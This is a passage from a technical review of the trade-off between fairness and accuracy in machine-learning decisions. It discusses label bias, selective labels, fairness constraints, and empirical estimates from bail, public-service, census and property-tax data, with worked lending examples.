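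### Experiments with known label errors

Researchers seldom have the true labels, so they usually test this idea by creating the errors themselves. In *Unlocking Fairness*, Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019) generated synthetic datasets in which the true labels did not depend on group but the recorded labels did. They also took the COMPAS data, treated the recorded reoffending labels as true, and added errors. Because the two groups in that data have different base rates, they made a second version of the COMPAS data by dropping cases until the rates were equal.

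They then trained several classifiers on the biased labels. One had no fairness requirement, and the others used reweighing, a penalty on differences in acceptance rates in the training data, or a similar penalty on a large set of unlabelled cases. The penalties compared the groups' average predicted probabilities, so they needed no labels. The researchers measured accuracy by the F1 score, which combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of actual positives that a model finds.

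The fairer classifiers sometimes scored worse on the biased labels, as most earlier studies had found. But they scored better on the true labels than the classifier with no fairness requirement, and their advantage grew as the researchers added more label errors. When the groups' true base rates differed, the fairness requirement lowered accuracy on the true labels when there were few errors and raised it only once there were enough. The running example follows the same pattern and breaks even at 9.6%.

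A second experiment kept the label errors at 20% and removed positive cases of the protected group from the training data. The ordinary classifier became unfair to the protected group. Reweighing and the penalty on the training data equalized rates in a sample that no longer resembled the population, so they overcorrected and became unfair to the other group. The penalty on unlabelled cases kept acceptance rates nearly equal and improved accuracy on both sets of labels.

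Wick and colleagues concede that their argument can look circular, since they assume the truth is fair and then find that fairness helps to reach it. They reply that the result was not guaranteed, because a classifier that guesses at random is also fair. That is true, but their main results still depend on errors they designed themselves. According to the review summary posted by NeurIPS, which published the work in 2019, reviewers were enthusiastic about the ideas but dissatisfied with the experiments.

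Some later evidence comes from errors that people actually made. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) uses two sets of labels for 856 students. One records whether each student passed an exam, and the other comes from human annotators whom researchers had primed to be biased against male students. A method that explicitly modelled the bias did better than standard fairness methods when tested on the exam results, but appeared to do worse when tested on the biased judgements. *ABCFair* (2024) compares fairness methods on school-performance data that also have biased and unbiased labels. As fairness increased, accuracy fell when measured on the biased labels but rose when measured on the unbiased ones. Methods with a better trade-off on the biased labels tended to do worse on the unbiased ones, so a lender that chooses a method by its trade-off on the recorded labels may choose badly.

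These datasets show that the reversal can occur with human errors, but not how often. The priming made bias likely, and an exam result is a cleaner standard than most institutions have. *ProbLog4Fairness* also sets aside any historical bias in who passes exams.

Even a small rate of mislabelling can make a model less fair. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) relabels some of a disadvantaged group's positive training cases as negative. This reduced equal opportunity much more than under-representing the group in the data did, mostly by lowering the group's true positive rate. With weak label noise, leaving the group out of the training data gave fairer results than including its mislabelled records.

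### When a constraint finds the best rule

In the running example, the constraint recovers only part of the lost accuracy. Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, prove that under some conditions the constraint can recover all the lost accuracy. In their model, the best rule accepts the same share of each group and has the same error rate e in both, with errors equally likely for everyone. The training data for group A are sound. The data for group B may include only a share β₊ of the true positives and a share β₋ of the true negatives, and may list a share m of the remaining positives as negatives.

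For example, suppose the groups are the same size and, in each, half the members have a true score of 0.8 and the rest have 0.2. The best rule accepts everyone at 0.8 and is right 80% of the time. Now suppose the records mislabel half of group B's repayers as defaulters. The group's recorded scores fall to 0.4 and 0.1, so a lender without a constraint refuses the whole group.

| Rule | Accuracy on recorded labels | Accuracy on true labels |
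|---|---|---|
| No constraint: accept A's high scorers and nobody in B | 77.5% | 65% |
| Equal opportunity: accept the high scorers in both groups | 72.5% | 80% |
| Refuse everyone | 62.5% | 50% |

Under equal opportunity, a lender that refuses all of group B must also refuse all of group A, which is unattractive because group A's labels are accurate. The constraint lowers accuracy by 5 points on the recorded labels but raises it by 15 on the true ones. It works because the records mislabel repayers at random. Of group B's true repayers, 80% have high scores, as do 80% of those still recorded as repayers, so the flawed labels still give the correct true positive rate.

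Blum and Stangl show that the most accurate rule on the biased data that satisfies equal opportunity is also the best rule on the true data if two inequalities hold:

π_A(1 − 2e) + π_B[(1 − e)β₊(1 − 2m) − eβ₋] > 0

π_A(1 − 2e) + π_B[(1 − e)β₋ − eβ₊(1 − 2m)] > 0

The first inequality means that the best rule makes fewer errors on the biased data than refusing everyone, and the second means that it makes fewer than accepting everyone. In the example, the first holds as long as the records mislabel fewer than 75% of group B's repayers. Beyond that point, the constrained lender refuses everyone. If group B makes up at most a third of the population and e is below a quarter, both inequalities hold no matter how severe the bias is.

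The other fairness methods recover the best rule less often:

| Method | Some of B's positives are missing | Some of B's positives are mislabelled | Both, and negatives may be missing too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | Yes, if the inequalities hold | Yes, if the inequalities hold | Yes, if the inequalities hold |
| Equalized odds | Yes, if the inequalities hold | No | No |
| Reweighing | Yes | Yes | No |

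Equalized odds fails because the lender counts mislabelled repayers as defaulters when measuring the false positive rate. In the example, the best rule has a recorded false positive rate of 20% in group A and 40% in group B, so the constraint rules it out. *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms* (2022) examines the same problem in simulations. When 40% of the majority group's labels are wrong, the best model has true positive and true negative rates of 0.6 for that group. If the minority group has a different label error rate, the model's rates differ between the groups, which violates equalized odds.

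Reweighing can fail when biases cancel out in the base rate. Suppose group B has 100 repayers and 300 defaulters, but the data omit two-thirds of the defaulters and list half the repayers as defaulters. That leaves 200 people, 50 of them with positive labels. The base rate is still 25%, so reweighing changes nothing, but half the people the best rule would accept now have negative labels.

Demographic parity fails when positive cases are missing. If a perfect rule accepts half of each group and half of group B's positives are missing from the data, it appears to accept only a third of group B. Mislabelling positives doesn't change who is accepted, so a rule with equal acceptance rates still satisfies demographic parity, although Blum and Stangl consider the constraint inadequate in this case too. In *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, Sharma and Deshpande (2023)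 derive conditions for demographic parity that reduce to the two inequalities for equal opportunity when mislabelling is the only problem.

Sharma and Deshpande also relax the assumption that the best rule is equally reliable for everyone. The same inequalities are sufficient if the rule's error rate varies from person to person, as long as it never exceeds a limit below one half. That limit leaves a gap in the middle of the scale where nobody has a score, so the fairness constraint can move the cut-offs within the gap without changing any decisions.

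The lender with evenly spread scores has no such gap, so its cut-offs settle at a true score of 0.556 instead of 0.5. For cases like this, Sharma and Deshpande compare the constrained rule with one that may leave difficult cases undecided for a fixed penalty. Applied to the lender, their theorem guarantees correct decisions for everyone with a true score below 0.444 or above 0.556, but not for people in between. Another of their results applies to any family of models, provided that the best model is fair and remains the best when the scores are slightly distorted.

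Equal opportunity can fail when bias compounds over time. In the two-score example, if each new set of records mislabels 20% of the group B repayers who were still labeled correctly, the constraint yields the best rule after six rounds but not after seven. Sharma and Deshpande derive limits of this kind for a more general model, but they warn that such simple models do not capture how historical and cultural biases interact.

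All these theorems require the best rule to be fair on the true data, and most also assume equal base rates. Blum and Stangl acknowledge that equal base rates may be unrealistic in some settings. They defend the assumption for crimes that two groups commit at similar rates but that lead to far more arrests in one group. A lender would need comparable evidence about its own borrowers before relying on their result.

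### When the features are distorted

Dutta and colleagues also attribute the trade-off to distorted data, but they place the distortion in the features. They assume that the recorded labels are true, which they describe as consistent with "what you see is what you get". In their account, past differences in opportunity make one group's positive and negative cases harder to tell apart. They call the ease of telling them apart separability and measure it with Chernoff exponents.

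According to their Theorem 1, there is no trade-off if the two groups are equally separable, because the most accurate rule for each group also satisfies their version of equal opportunity. If group B is less separable, the most accurate rules are unfair, and any fair pair of threshold rules is less accurate than the best rule for at least one group.

In their example, group B's exam scores follow the two bell curves described earlier, with averages of 1 and 4 and a best cut-off of 2.5. In group A the averages are 0 and 4, so the best cut-off is 2. These cut-offs reject 2.3% of the qualified people in group A and 6.7% in group B. Lowering group B's cut-off to 2 equalizes these rates, but it raises the share of unqualified people accepted in group B from 6.7% to 15.9% and the group's overall error rate from 6.7% to 9.1%.

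Theorem 2 states that there is always an ideal pair of distributions for group B, as separable as group A's, on which the fair rule is also the most accurate. In this example, the ideal distributions have averages of 0 and 4, the same as group A's, and a cut-off of 2 gives an error rate of 2.3%. The rule that lost 2.4 points of accuracy on the given data is therefore the most accurate rule on the ideal data.

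The theorem shows that such distributions exist, but it gives no reason to think they describe the real group B. In this example, the same construction could justify an unfair rule. Suppose a college sets group B's cut-off at 3, which rejects 15.9% of the group's qualified applicants. If group B's averages were 1 and 5, a cut-off of 3 would be the most accurate, and the group would again be as separable as group A. The college could then claim that its rule was optimal in an ideal world.

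Dutta and colleagues acknowledge that the ideal distributions are not unique without further assumptions. They suggest choosing the pair closest to the given data, but closeness to distorted data is not evidence of what the undistorted data would look like. A college would need independent evidence, such as how students with the same exam score perform later. Dutta and colleagues also show that extra features can make a group more separable.

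### Fairness against past unfairness

Cooper and Abrams draw a more radical conclusion from label bias. They argue that if past unfairness shaped the labels, then accuracy on those labels partly measures agreement with that unfairness. They call the resulting trade-off "tautological" because it is between fairness and unfairness. In their view, treating such accuracy as valid favours privileged groups and preserves the status quo.

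How far this charge is right depends on the rate of mislabelling. If the records mislabel 20% of group B's repayers, the charge fits the running example well, since the recorded loss of 35 correct decisions per 10,000 is actually a gain of 47. At 5%, there is still a true loss, about half the recorded one. At 0%, the recorded loss is the true loss. Label bias gives researchers good reason to doubt a measured trade-off, but they cannot conclude that every trade-off is an illusion without evidence about the labels in each case.

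They also accuse researchers, including Dutta and colleagues, of contradicting themselves by admitting that labels are noisy and then treating them as true. The accusation does not quite fit Dutta and colleagues, who attribute the noise to the features and openly assume that the labels are correct. Their work does leave out label bias, though, and its "ideal" data is not a remedy for biased labels.

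Cooper and Abrams also claim that, to their knowledge, no earlier work had tried to model past unfairness and remove it. At least three studies from 2019 had done so. Wick and colleagues simulated it, and Blum and Stangl proved when a fairness constraint corrects it. *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* (2019) assumes that a biased but otherwise well-meaning agent altered unknown true labels, and derives weights that make training on the recorded labels equivalent to training on the true ones. Cooper and Abrams do credit Wick and colleagues in a footnote for pointing out that researchers often acknowledge label bias when designing models but ignore it when evaluating them.

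They propose putting a Bayesian prior on past unfairness, assigning a probability to each possible amount of it. In the running example, a lender might consider every mislabelling rate from 0% to 20% equally likely. Demographic parity would then add about 3 correct decisions per 10,000 on average. A lender who thought low rates more likely could expect it to reduce the number of correct decisions. The calculation makes the assumption about past unfairness explicit, but somebody still has to choose the prior, and Cooper and Abrams note that such models would add their own normative assumptions.

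### Outcomes nobody observed

Selective labels are a different problem, because the lender knows which outcomes are missing. Suppose 1,000 applicants in group B have identical features. Loan officers lent to 300 of them, and 180 repaid. Depending on how many of the other 700 would have repaid, the repayment rate for all 1,000 could be anywhere from 18% to 88%. The 60% rate observed among borrowers applies to everyone only if the loan officers' choices were unrelated to who would repay.

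Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, work out what a lender can learn about the frontier when some outcomes are missing. They keep the two groups' error rates separate and measure fairness by the gap in acceptance rates, so their frontier compares algorithms on three measures instead of two. Missing outcomes affect the error rates but not the gap, which depends only on the lender's decisions.

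Missing outcomes affect the performance of the current algorithm and of every alternative, which makes it difficult to test whether the current algorithm could be on the frontier. Liu and colleagues prove that checking one scenario is enough. In this scenario, among the people whose outcomes are missing, everyone the current algorithm would refuse defaults and everyone it would accept repays. This is the most favourable case for the current algorithm, so if it is not on the frontier here, it is not on the frontier under any other set of missing outcomes.

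They also prove the stronger result that, when the current algorithm fails this test, one alternative reduces the error rate in both groups without widening the gap, whatever the missing outcomes are. The method finds the alternative with the largest reduction it can guarantee for both groups. This alternative does not use group membership as an input.

A lender can be certain that accepting a group of applicants is more accurate than refusing them without seeing every outcome. Suppose the current algorithm refuses 1,000 applicants with the same features, but loan officers had lent to 700 of them and 560 repaid. Even if the other 300 would all have defaulted, 56% of the 1,000 would repay, so accepting them all is more accurate than refusing them all. If the officers had lent to only 300 and 240 had repaid, the observed repayment rate would still be 80%, but the other 700 might all have defaulted,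 in which case refusing everyone would be more accurate.

A lender can estimate the whole frontier if it also assumes that, among people with the same recorded features, those who received loans repay at the same rate as those who were refused would have. Liu and colleagues then give more weight to the outcomes of borrowers who were unlikely to be approved. A borrower with a one-in-four chance of approval counts four times, representing themselves and three similar applicants who were refused. The assumption fails if loan officers relied on something they did not record, such as an impression from an interview.

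The paper is a preliminary draft from October 2026 and does not yet include applications to real data. Even its results without that assumption exclude combinations of features with no observed outcomes, only repayments, or only defaults. They also take the observed outcomes as true, so they do not protect against label bias. If a lender has lent to fewer than half the applicants with some set of features, it cannot rule out from its records alone that refusing all of them would be more accurate, even if every loan was repaid.

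## How large is the trade-off when it is measured?

Estimates of the trade-off from real data range from a 9% rise in violent crime to no detectable loss. They differ partly because researchers compare the fairer rule with different alternatives, such as the best rule for the same scores, the model an agency would otherwise have chosen, or counties' existing tax assessments.

### Bail in Broward County

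Corbett-Davies and colleagues used data that ProPublica had collected in Broward County to make one of the best-known estimates of the trade-off. Their sample was 3,377 black and white defendants who had received a COMPAS score within 30 days of arrest. Each had either been re-arrested for a violent crime within two years or spent two years at liberty without such an arrest.

They fitted their own risk model to all the available features except race. It ranked defendants slightly better than COMPAS, giving a randomly chosen reoffender a higher score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender 75% of the time, compared with 73% for COMPAS. They then chose cut-offs that would detain 30% of defendants, the share that COMPAS rates as medium or high risk. They repeated this on 100 random splits of the data, using 70% to fit the model and choose the cut-offs and 30% to test them.

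With a single cut-off, the rule detained 40% of black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among people with no violent re-arrest, it detained 32% of black defendants and 14% of white defendants. Each fairness constraint removed one such disparity at an estimated cost in crime:

| Constraint | Increase in violent crime by released defendants | Detainees whom the single cut-off would release |
|---|---|---|
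| Demographic parity | 9% | 17% |
| Predictive equality | 7% | 14% |
| Conditional statistical parity, given prior convictions | 4% | 10% |

The number of detainees is fixed, so each lower-risk person the court detains takes the place of a higher-risk one. Among 1,000 defendants, demographic parity would replace about 51 of the 300 detainees. The 4% figure depends on treating prior convictions as the only legitimate reason for different detention rates. If every feature counted as legitimate, the constraint would not change any decisions, so there would be no trade-off.

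The baseline is the rule that prevents the most violent crime given these scores. Corbett-Davies and colleagues did not compare the constrained rules with the decisions of Broward County's judges, so their figures do not show whether crime would rise if a court adopted one of these rules.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) object in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* that such estimates treat re-arrest as a measure of crime. They argue that, because of label bias, a constraint that makes predictions of re-arrest less accurate need not do the same to predictions of actual violence. They acknowledge that reliable data exist only on who gets arrested, so the true figure could be higher than 9%, lower, or even negative.

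### Short lists in public services

Many public agencies use predictions to decide whom to help when they can help only a fixed number of people. In *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020) studied four problems of this kind. They had worked on three with government agencies, and for the fourth they used public data from the crowdfunding site DonorsChoose and imagined a support programme for it.

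| Setting | Outcome to predict | Base rate | Length of list | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health outreach, Johnson County, Kansas | Jail booking within a year | 12% | 500 | Race |
| Housing inspections, San Jose, California | Safety violation within a year | 43% | 500 | Neighbourhood income |
| School dropout, El Salvador | Student does not return next year | 25% | 10,000 | Students over the usual age for their grade, and others |
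| Classroom projects, DonorsChoose | Project not fully funded within four months | 24% | 1,000 | School poverty |

They measured performance by precision, the share of people or cases on the list that turned out to have the predicted outcome. They measured fairness by the ratio between the groups' true positive rates, so a ratio of one meant equal opportunity. They trained many models on past data, used data from a later period to choose a model and group cut-offs, and tested the result on data from a still later period. The baseline was the model they would have chosen for precision alone.

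Without an adjustment, every setting had large disparities. In Johnson County, the true positive rate was 50% higher for white people than for others, and the disparity in El Salvador reached 250%. Separate cut-offs greatly reduced these disparities and changed precision by no more than one percentage point in any setting. One point corresponds to 5 people on the list in Johnson County and 100 students in El Salvador. The differences in precision were not statistically significant, with p-values from 0.47 to 0.84. These tests are weak evidence by themselves, because each setting had only five to ten test periods, but the observed differences were also small.

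When the list has a fixed length, each adjustment takes the lowest-ranked person in one group off the list and adds the next person in line from the other. The loss therefore depends on the gap between their scores. Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that the loss is small for short lists because true positives are common near a high cut-off, so a small shift is enough to equalize the rates. They expect larger losses where agencies can help more people and the lists are longer.

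The example of the lender with evenly spread scores shows that a short list can also make the loss larger. If the lender can lend to only 10% of borrowers, a single cut-off of 0.8 gives every loan to group A, and borrowers repay 90% of the loans. Equal opportunity requires cut-offs of 0.9 in group A and 0.72 in group B, which lowers the repayment rate to 85.5%. If the lender made as many loans as it did with a cut-off of 0.5, the constraint would lower the repayment rate only from 70.7% to 70.3%. The loss is larger with the short list because nobody in group B has a score above 0.8. A capacity limit keeps the loss small only if both groups have people near the top of the ranking.

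Rodolfa and colleagues also varied the length of the list in the Johnson County data, and the adjustment barely changed precision at any length they tried. This makes the finding more robust, but it doesn't support their explanation, which predicts a greater loss of precision as the list gets longer.

The researchers also tried choosing the best model for each group separately. This worked less well for Hispanic people, who made up about 11% of the Johnson County data, probably because a model can look good by chance when tested on so few people. When they resampled the data to raise the Hispanic share above 20%, the method became competitive.

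### Comparing methods at the same disparity

A fairness method can lower accuracy because the fairness constraint requires it or because the method is poor. In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) designed a comparison to separate these two causes. They point out that researchers often compare methods that start from different underlying models or leave different amounts of disparity.

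Suppose one model has an accuracy of 80% and a disparity of 20 points, while another, trained with a fairness constraint, has an accuracy of 78% and a disparity of 5 points. Neither is better on both measures. Cruz and Hardt would "unprocess" the second model by choosing new group cut-offs for its scores that maximize accuracy, ignoring fairness. If its accuracy rises only to 79%, the first model has the better scores. The next step is to adjust the first model's cut-offs to leave a disparity of 5 points and check whether its accuracy is still at least 78%.

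They tested this on five prediction tasks from the 2018 American Community Survey, a US census survey, and on the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey (MEPS), which covers Americans' use of health care. The census tasks had between 0.6 and 2.3 million records each. For each task, they trained 1,000 models, 50 for each of 20 combinations of learning algorithm and fairness method. They repeated the census tasks with two racial groups instead of four, which brought the total to 11,000 models. They measured disparity as the largest difference between any two groups in either the true positive rate or the false positive rate, so zero meant equalized odds.

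In every test, adjusting the group cut-offs of the model with the highest accuracy after unprocessing gave results that matched or beat every other model's at every level of disparity, within the margin of error. The more elaborate methods had no advantage, even though the reductions method of Agarwal and colleagues took at least ten times as long to train as an ordinary model. Methods that altered the data before training often lost much more accuracy than necessary.

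On three of the five census tasks with four groups, a model trained with a fairness method produced the most accurate scores, perhaps because some of these methods use more computation. The lender can still choose the balance between accuracy and fairness after training by moving the cut-offs.

Cruz and Hardt compare methods and do not give a single figure for the accuracy lost to fairness. Their result also depends, in theory, on the scores being close to the true probabilities. That condition is plausible for large tables of census data, but they did not test images or text. Their margins of error were widest on MEPS, the smallest dataset.

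Sharma and colleagues measured how far existing methods fall short of the best possible rule. They estimated the frontier from soft labels, which give each case a probability instead of a yes or no. On synthetic data, images and the Adult data, most of the methods they tested made more errors than the estimated minimum. Many did so even when they were not required to reduce disparity, so part of their error did not come from the fairness requirement.

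Adjusting cut-offs can also appear to reduce accuracy a lot if the software starts to optimize for a different objective at the same time. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, applied one tool for setting group cut-offs to eight prediction problems. For some of them, Narla also measured the loss of accuracy by subtracting the adjusted model's accuracy from the original model's.

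Narla had set the tool to maximize balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive rate and the true negative rate, while the original models used the ordinary cut-off. If 20% of people have a positive label, balanced accuracy is highest with a cut-off of 0.2. The tool then gives a positive prediction to someone with a score of 0.3, although that prediction is wrong 70% of the time. This lower cut-off would reduce ordinary accuracy even without a fairness constraint, so comparing the tool with the original models can overstate how much accuracy is lost to fairness when positive labels are rare.

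### Retraining the same model

Most experiments train a few models and compare their averages. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, show that this can be unreliable. They drew 101 random samples from the same training data, trained a model on each, and asked how often two of the models would agree about the same person. If B₁ models predict a positive label, B₀ predict a negative one and B is the total, this self-consistency is

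1 − 2B₀B₁ / (B(B − 1)).

Self-consistency equals 1 when all the models agree and about 0.5 when they split evenly. A value of 0.7 means about 18 of the 101 models disagree with the rest. On the COMPAS data, about half the people in the test set had a self-consistency below 0.7. For nearly a quarter it was close to 0.5, so their prediction depended almost entirely on which sample the model was trained on.

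Measured disparities varied too. Cooper and colleagues trained logistic regression models on COMPAS and compared white defendants with all others. The difference in false positive rates averaged 2.1 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 1.8. A researcher who trained one model with a fairness method and one without could easily mistake a difference of this size for the effect of the method.

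They then combined the models by majority vote and withheld a prediction when self-consistency was below 0.75. On COMPAS, this matched the best published accuracy without a fairness constraint, and false positive rates differed by 1.8 to 3.0 points. Error rates were also close to equal on almost every other dataset, including mortgage data from New York (244,107 records) and Texas (576,978 records). They conclude that there is little empirical evidence of a trade-off between fairness and accuracy.

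That conclusion goes too far, because withholding predictions leaves out difficult cases. On COMPAS, a simple vote among random forests would withhold a prediction for almost half the defendants. On an old version of the Adult data, the error rate among the withheld cases was close to 40%, compared with 17% for ordinary models on everyone. Somebody still has to decide those cases, and the reported disparity does not include them. Equal error rates also do not imply equal acceptance rates, so enforcing demographic parity might still lower accuracy.

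The result for COMPAS also depends on how the researchers set up the problem. Using data from the same source, Corbett-Davies and colleagues found a difference of 18 percentage points in false positive rates between black and white defendants when they counted only violent re-arrests and set the detention rate at 30%. A claim that the COMPAS data are "close to fair" therefore holds for a particular outcome, cut-off and pair of groups.

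### Property taxes

The largest measurement comes from a setting where nobody imposed a fairness constraint. American counties tax homes in proportion to their estimated value, and assessors tend to overvalue cheap homes and undervalue expensive ones. Owners of cheaper homes therefore often pay too much, which makes the tax what economists call regressive. In *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent*, Smith, Harvey and colleagues (2026) studied 26 million home sales from 2018 to 2023, covering 95% of US counties. They treated the sale price as the home's true value and counted less regressive assessments as fairer.

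The usual cause of regressive assessments is a lack of information. An assessor who knows little about a house has to guess something near the local average, which is too high for a cheap house and too low for an expensive one. Better information spreads the estimates out. Smith and colleagues prove that if two models have the same average prediction, the change in fairness from model A to model B has the same sign as

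(Var_B − Var_A) − (MSE_B − MSE_A),

where Var is the variance of a model's predictions and MSE is its mean squared error. If model B has a smaller error and more varied predictions, it is both more accurate and fairer. If its predictions vary less, fairness may fall although accuracy rises.

The first experiment compared two models for each of 2,059 counties. One used three features of each property, such as building size and year of construction, and the other used between 1 and 12 more. The extra features significantly changed both accuracy and fairness in 908 counties, and both improved in 907 of them. In the remaining 1,151 counties, at least one of the two did not change significantly.

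The three-feature models may have been so poor that any improvement would help, so the second experiment started from the assessments that counties already used. It covered 1,619 counties in states that do not cap annual increases in assessments. One model predicted sale prices from the current assessment and the date of sale, and the other also used Census data about the neighbourhood, such as income and education. Adding the Census data significantly changed both accuracy and fairness in 238 counties. Both improved in 229 of these, and there was a trade-off in the other 9.

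Tax appeals show how a trade-off can arise. Suppose a county assesses a $100,000 home at $120,000 and a $500,000 home at $550,000. The average error is 15%. If only the owner of the expensive home appeals, and the county corrects that assessment, the average error falls to 10%. But the cheaper home is still assessed 20% too high while the expensive one is now assessed correctly, so the tax has become more regressive. In Cook County, Illinois, owners of the most expensive fifth of homes appealed four times as often as owners of the cheapest fifth.

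These results do not contradict the Broward estimate. Corbett-Davies and colleagues kept the scores fixed and changed the cut-offs, while Smith and colleagues gave the model better information. The studies also used different fairness measures. A perfectly accurate assessment is also perfectly proportional, but a perfect prediction of violent crime could still violate demographic parity. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that trade-offs may be more common where assessors are already close to the frontier.

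### Language models as classifiers

A language model can also act as a classifier if the prompt describes a person and asks for a prediction, sometimes with a few example cases whose outcomes are known. *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* (2026) tests pretrained language models this way. Without examples, the models did no better than chance on the Adult data and had negligible racial disparities. Examples made them much more accurate, but disparities appeared in every model. The choice of examples affected the disparities more than the choice of model did.

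The starting point for this apparent trade-off was a classifier with no practical use. On COMPAS, the same models gave everyone the same prediction, whatever the examples. Such a model has no disparity because it treats both groups identically. But its accuracy is close to 50%, and a fairness figure means little when the model can't do the task.

In *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box*, Xian, Wan and Zhao (2025) adjusted the predictions of instruction-following language models to meet a fairness constraint. Some of these were commercial models that users cannot retrain. On five datasets, three of them tabular, this gave a better balance of accuracy and fairness than training a fair classifier on the original table or on the language model's internal representation of it. The result extends the case for adjusting a good model after training to these models, which Cruz and Hardt did not test.

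*Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes a way to build fairness into a general model that learns from many artificial prediction tasks and can then predict outcomes in a new table without further training. Like Zhao and Gordon's network, the model is penalized during training when a second component can infer people's sensitive attributes. On 120 census tasks and 12 others, the method improved demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds while accuracy stayed competitive. The experiments used a deliberately small model, so it is still unknown how much accuracy the strongest models of this type would lose.

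### Why the estimates differ

The main studies changed different things and measured the loss in different units:

| Study | What changed | Compared with | Unit of loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corbett-Davies and colleagues | Cut-offs | A single cut-off on the same scores | Violent crimes by released defendants |
| Rodolfa and colleagues | Cut-offs | The model chosen for precision alone | Precision on a list of fixed length |
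| Cruz and Hardt | Training method | The most accurate model, adjusted to the same disparity | Accuracy |
| Cooper and colleagues | Number of models, and who receives a prediction | The average single model | Error rates |
| Smith and colleagues | Features | A model with fewer features, or one based on current assessments | Percentage error in home values |

The sharpest contrast arises because the two studies started at different distances from the frontier. Corbett-Davies and colleagues started with the best rule for their scores, so any constraint that changed the rule had to increase expected crime. The assessments that Smith and colleagues started with could be improved on both measures.

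Some losses look larger than others partly because they are reported in different units. Suppose that under the single cut-off in Broward County, 100 of every 1,000 defendants were released and committed a violent crime. A 9% increase would mean 9 more such crimes, and 9 more of the 300 detainees would be people who would not have committed one. Precision would fall by 3 percentage points and accuracy by 1.8. The Broward loss would still be larger than the losses in public services if it were measured the same way, but the gap would be smaller than "9% more violent crime" and "negligible" suggest.

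When the outcome is rare or few people are selected, accuracy can barely change despite a loss that matters. If an agency selects 500 people out of 20,000 and makes 25 fewer correct selections, precision falls by 5 points. Accuracy falls by only 0.25 points, because the agency still classifies nearly everyone the same way.

The loss of accuracy also depends on the size of the original disparity. *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework* (2025) measures how accuracy changes with fairness on Adult, COMPAS, MEPS and German Credit, a dataset of loan applicants. Generally, the further the models moved from the disparity they had without a constraint, the more accuracy they lost. Differences in base rates often create a disparity in acceptance rates, which demographic parity requires the model to remove.

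Including fewer groups can make the disparity look smaller. On the census income task, the most accurate model in Cruz and Hardt's study had a disparity of 0.38 with four racial groups but only 0.16 with the two largest. On two other census tasks, the disparity between the two largest groups was below 0.01. A researcher who included only those two groups would find almost no trade-off on these two tasks, because there would be almost no disparity to remove.

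Many published estimates also rely on old or flawed datasets. Cruz and Hardt left out COMPAS because earlier researchers had found measurement errors in it and features that gave away the outcome. They left out German Credit because it has only 1,000 records, dating from 1973 to 1975, and its coding makes it impossible to recover each person's sex. *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework* reports erratic results on German Credit and attributes them to the dataset's size.

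With small groups, even the direction of an effect can be uncertain. Narla's cut-offs reduced disparity in only 9 of the 14 cases where it had been above 0.2, and increased it in 3 of the 4 where it had been below 0.05. In each of the other five high-disparity cases, the cut-offs did reduce disparity when Narla either excluded very small groups or chose the cut-offs on data the model had not seen in training.

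## Are the people the constraint is meant to help better off?

A fairness constraint can remove a disparity without improving any decision for the worse-off group. When it does bring that group more loans, some borrowers may end up worse off because they took them. Measures of accuracy and disparity don't capture either outcome, because researchers usually assume that fairness means making some rate equal across groups and that only the immediate effects of a decision count.

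### Two ways to equalize error rates

For the 200 borrowers in the first lending example, the most accurate rule gives the two groups unequal error rates. The lender can equalize them by also accepting the 15 members of group B with a score of 0.4. It can also equalize them by refusing half of the 30 members of group A with a score of 0.6, chosen at random, without changing any decisions for group B.

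| Rule | Loans to A | Loans to B | Repayers refused, A | Repayers refused, B | True positive rates | False positive rates | Accuracy on recorded labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | 70 | 45 | 6 | 10 | 90% and 75% | 40% and 25% | 76.5% |
| More loans to B | 70 | 60 | 6 | 4 | 90% and 90% | 40% and 40% | 75% |
| Fewer loans to A | 55 | 45 | 15 | 10 | 75% and 75% | 25% and 25% | 75% |

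Each change satisfies equalized odds and adds three errors, so a researcher who reports only accuracy and disparity cannot tell them apart. But lending more to group B gives loans to six more repayers in that group, while lending less to group A denies loans to nine repayers who would have received them and gives group B no additional loans.

*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) uses "levelling down" to mean making the better-off group worse off without helping the other group. Its main example is a system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white patients. A hospital can reduce the gap by changing the least certain "low risk" predictions for Black patients to "high risk". This causes more false alarms, but a missed cancer does more harm than an unnecessary scan. When further changes would cause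 too many false alarms, the hospital can close any remaining gap only by telling some white patients whom the system had flagged that they are at low risk. Suppose each group includes 100 people who will develop cancer, and the adjusted system finds 85 of them among white patients and 80 among Black patients. Equalising the rates this way means missing five more cancers among white patients without finding any more among Black patients.

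Levelling down is common because a parity constraint fixes the difference between two rates and says nothing about their level. Accepting everyone satisfies demographic parity, and so does accepting nobody. Developers choose among the permitted rules by accuracy, which usually means raising one group's rate and lowering the other's. For the lender with evenly spread scores, the alternatives under demographic parity are as follows, per 10,000 borrowers:

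| Way of reaching demographic parity | Cut-off, A | Cut-off, B | People in A who lose a loan | People in B who gain one | Extra errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | 0.556 | 0.444 | 278 | 347 | 35 |
| Raise B to A's rate | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0 | 625 | 63 |
| Lower A to B's rate | 0.625 | 0.500 | 625 | 0 | 78 |

About 147 of the 278 people who lose a loan under the most accurate rule would have repaid it. The lender could avoid all 278 refusals by making 28 more errors elsewhere. But if the lender could make only a fixed number of loans, each extra loan to group B would mean one fewer for group A. The short lists that Rodolfa and colleagues studied work this way, so the levelling-down objection does not apply to them.

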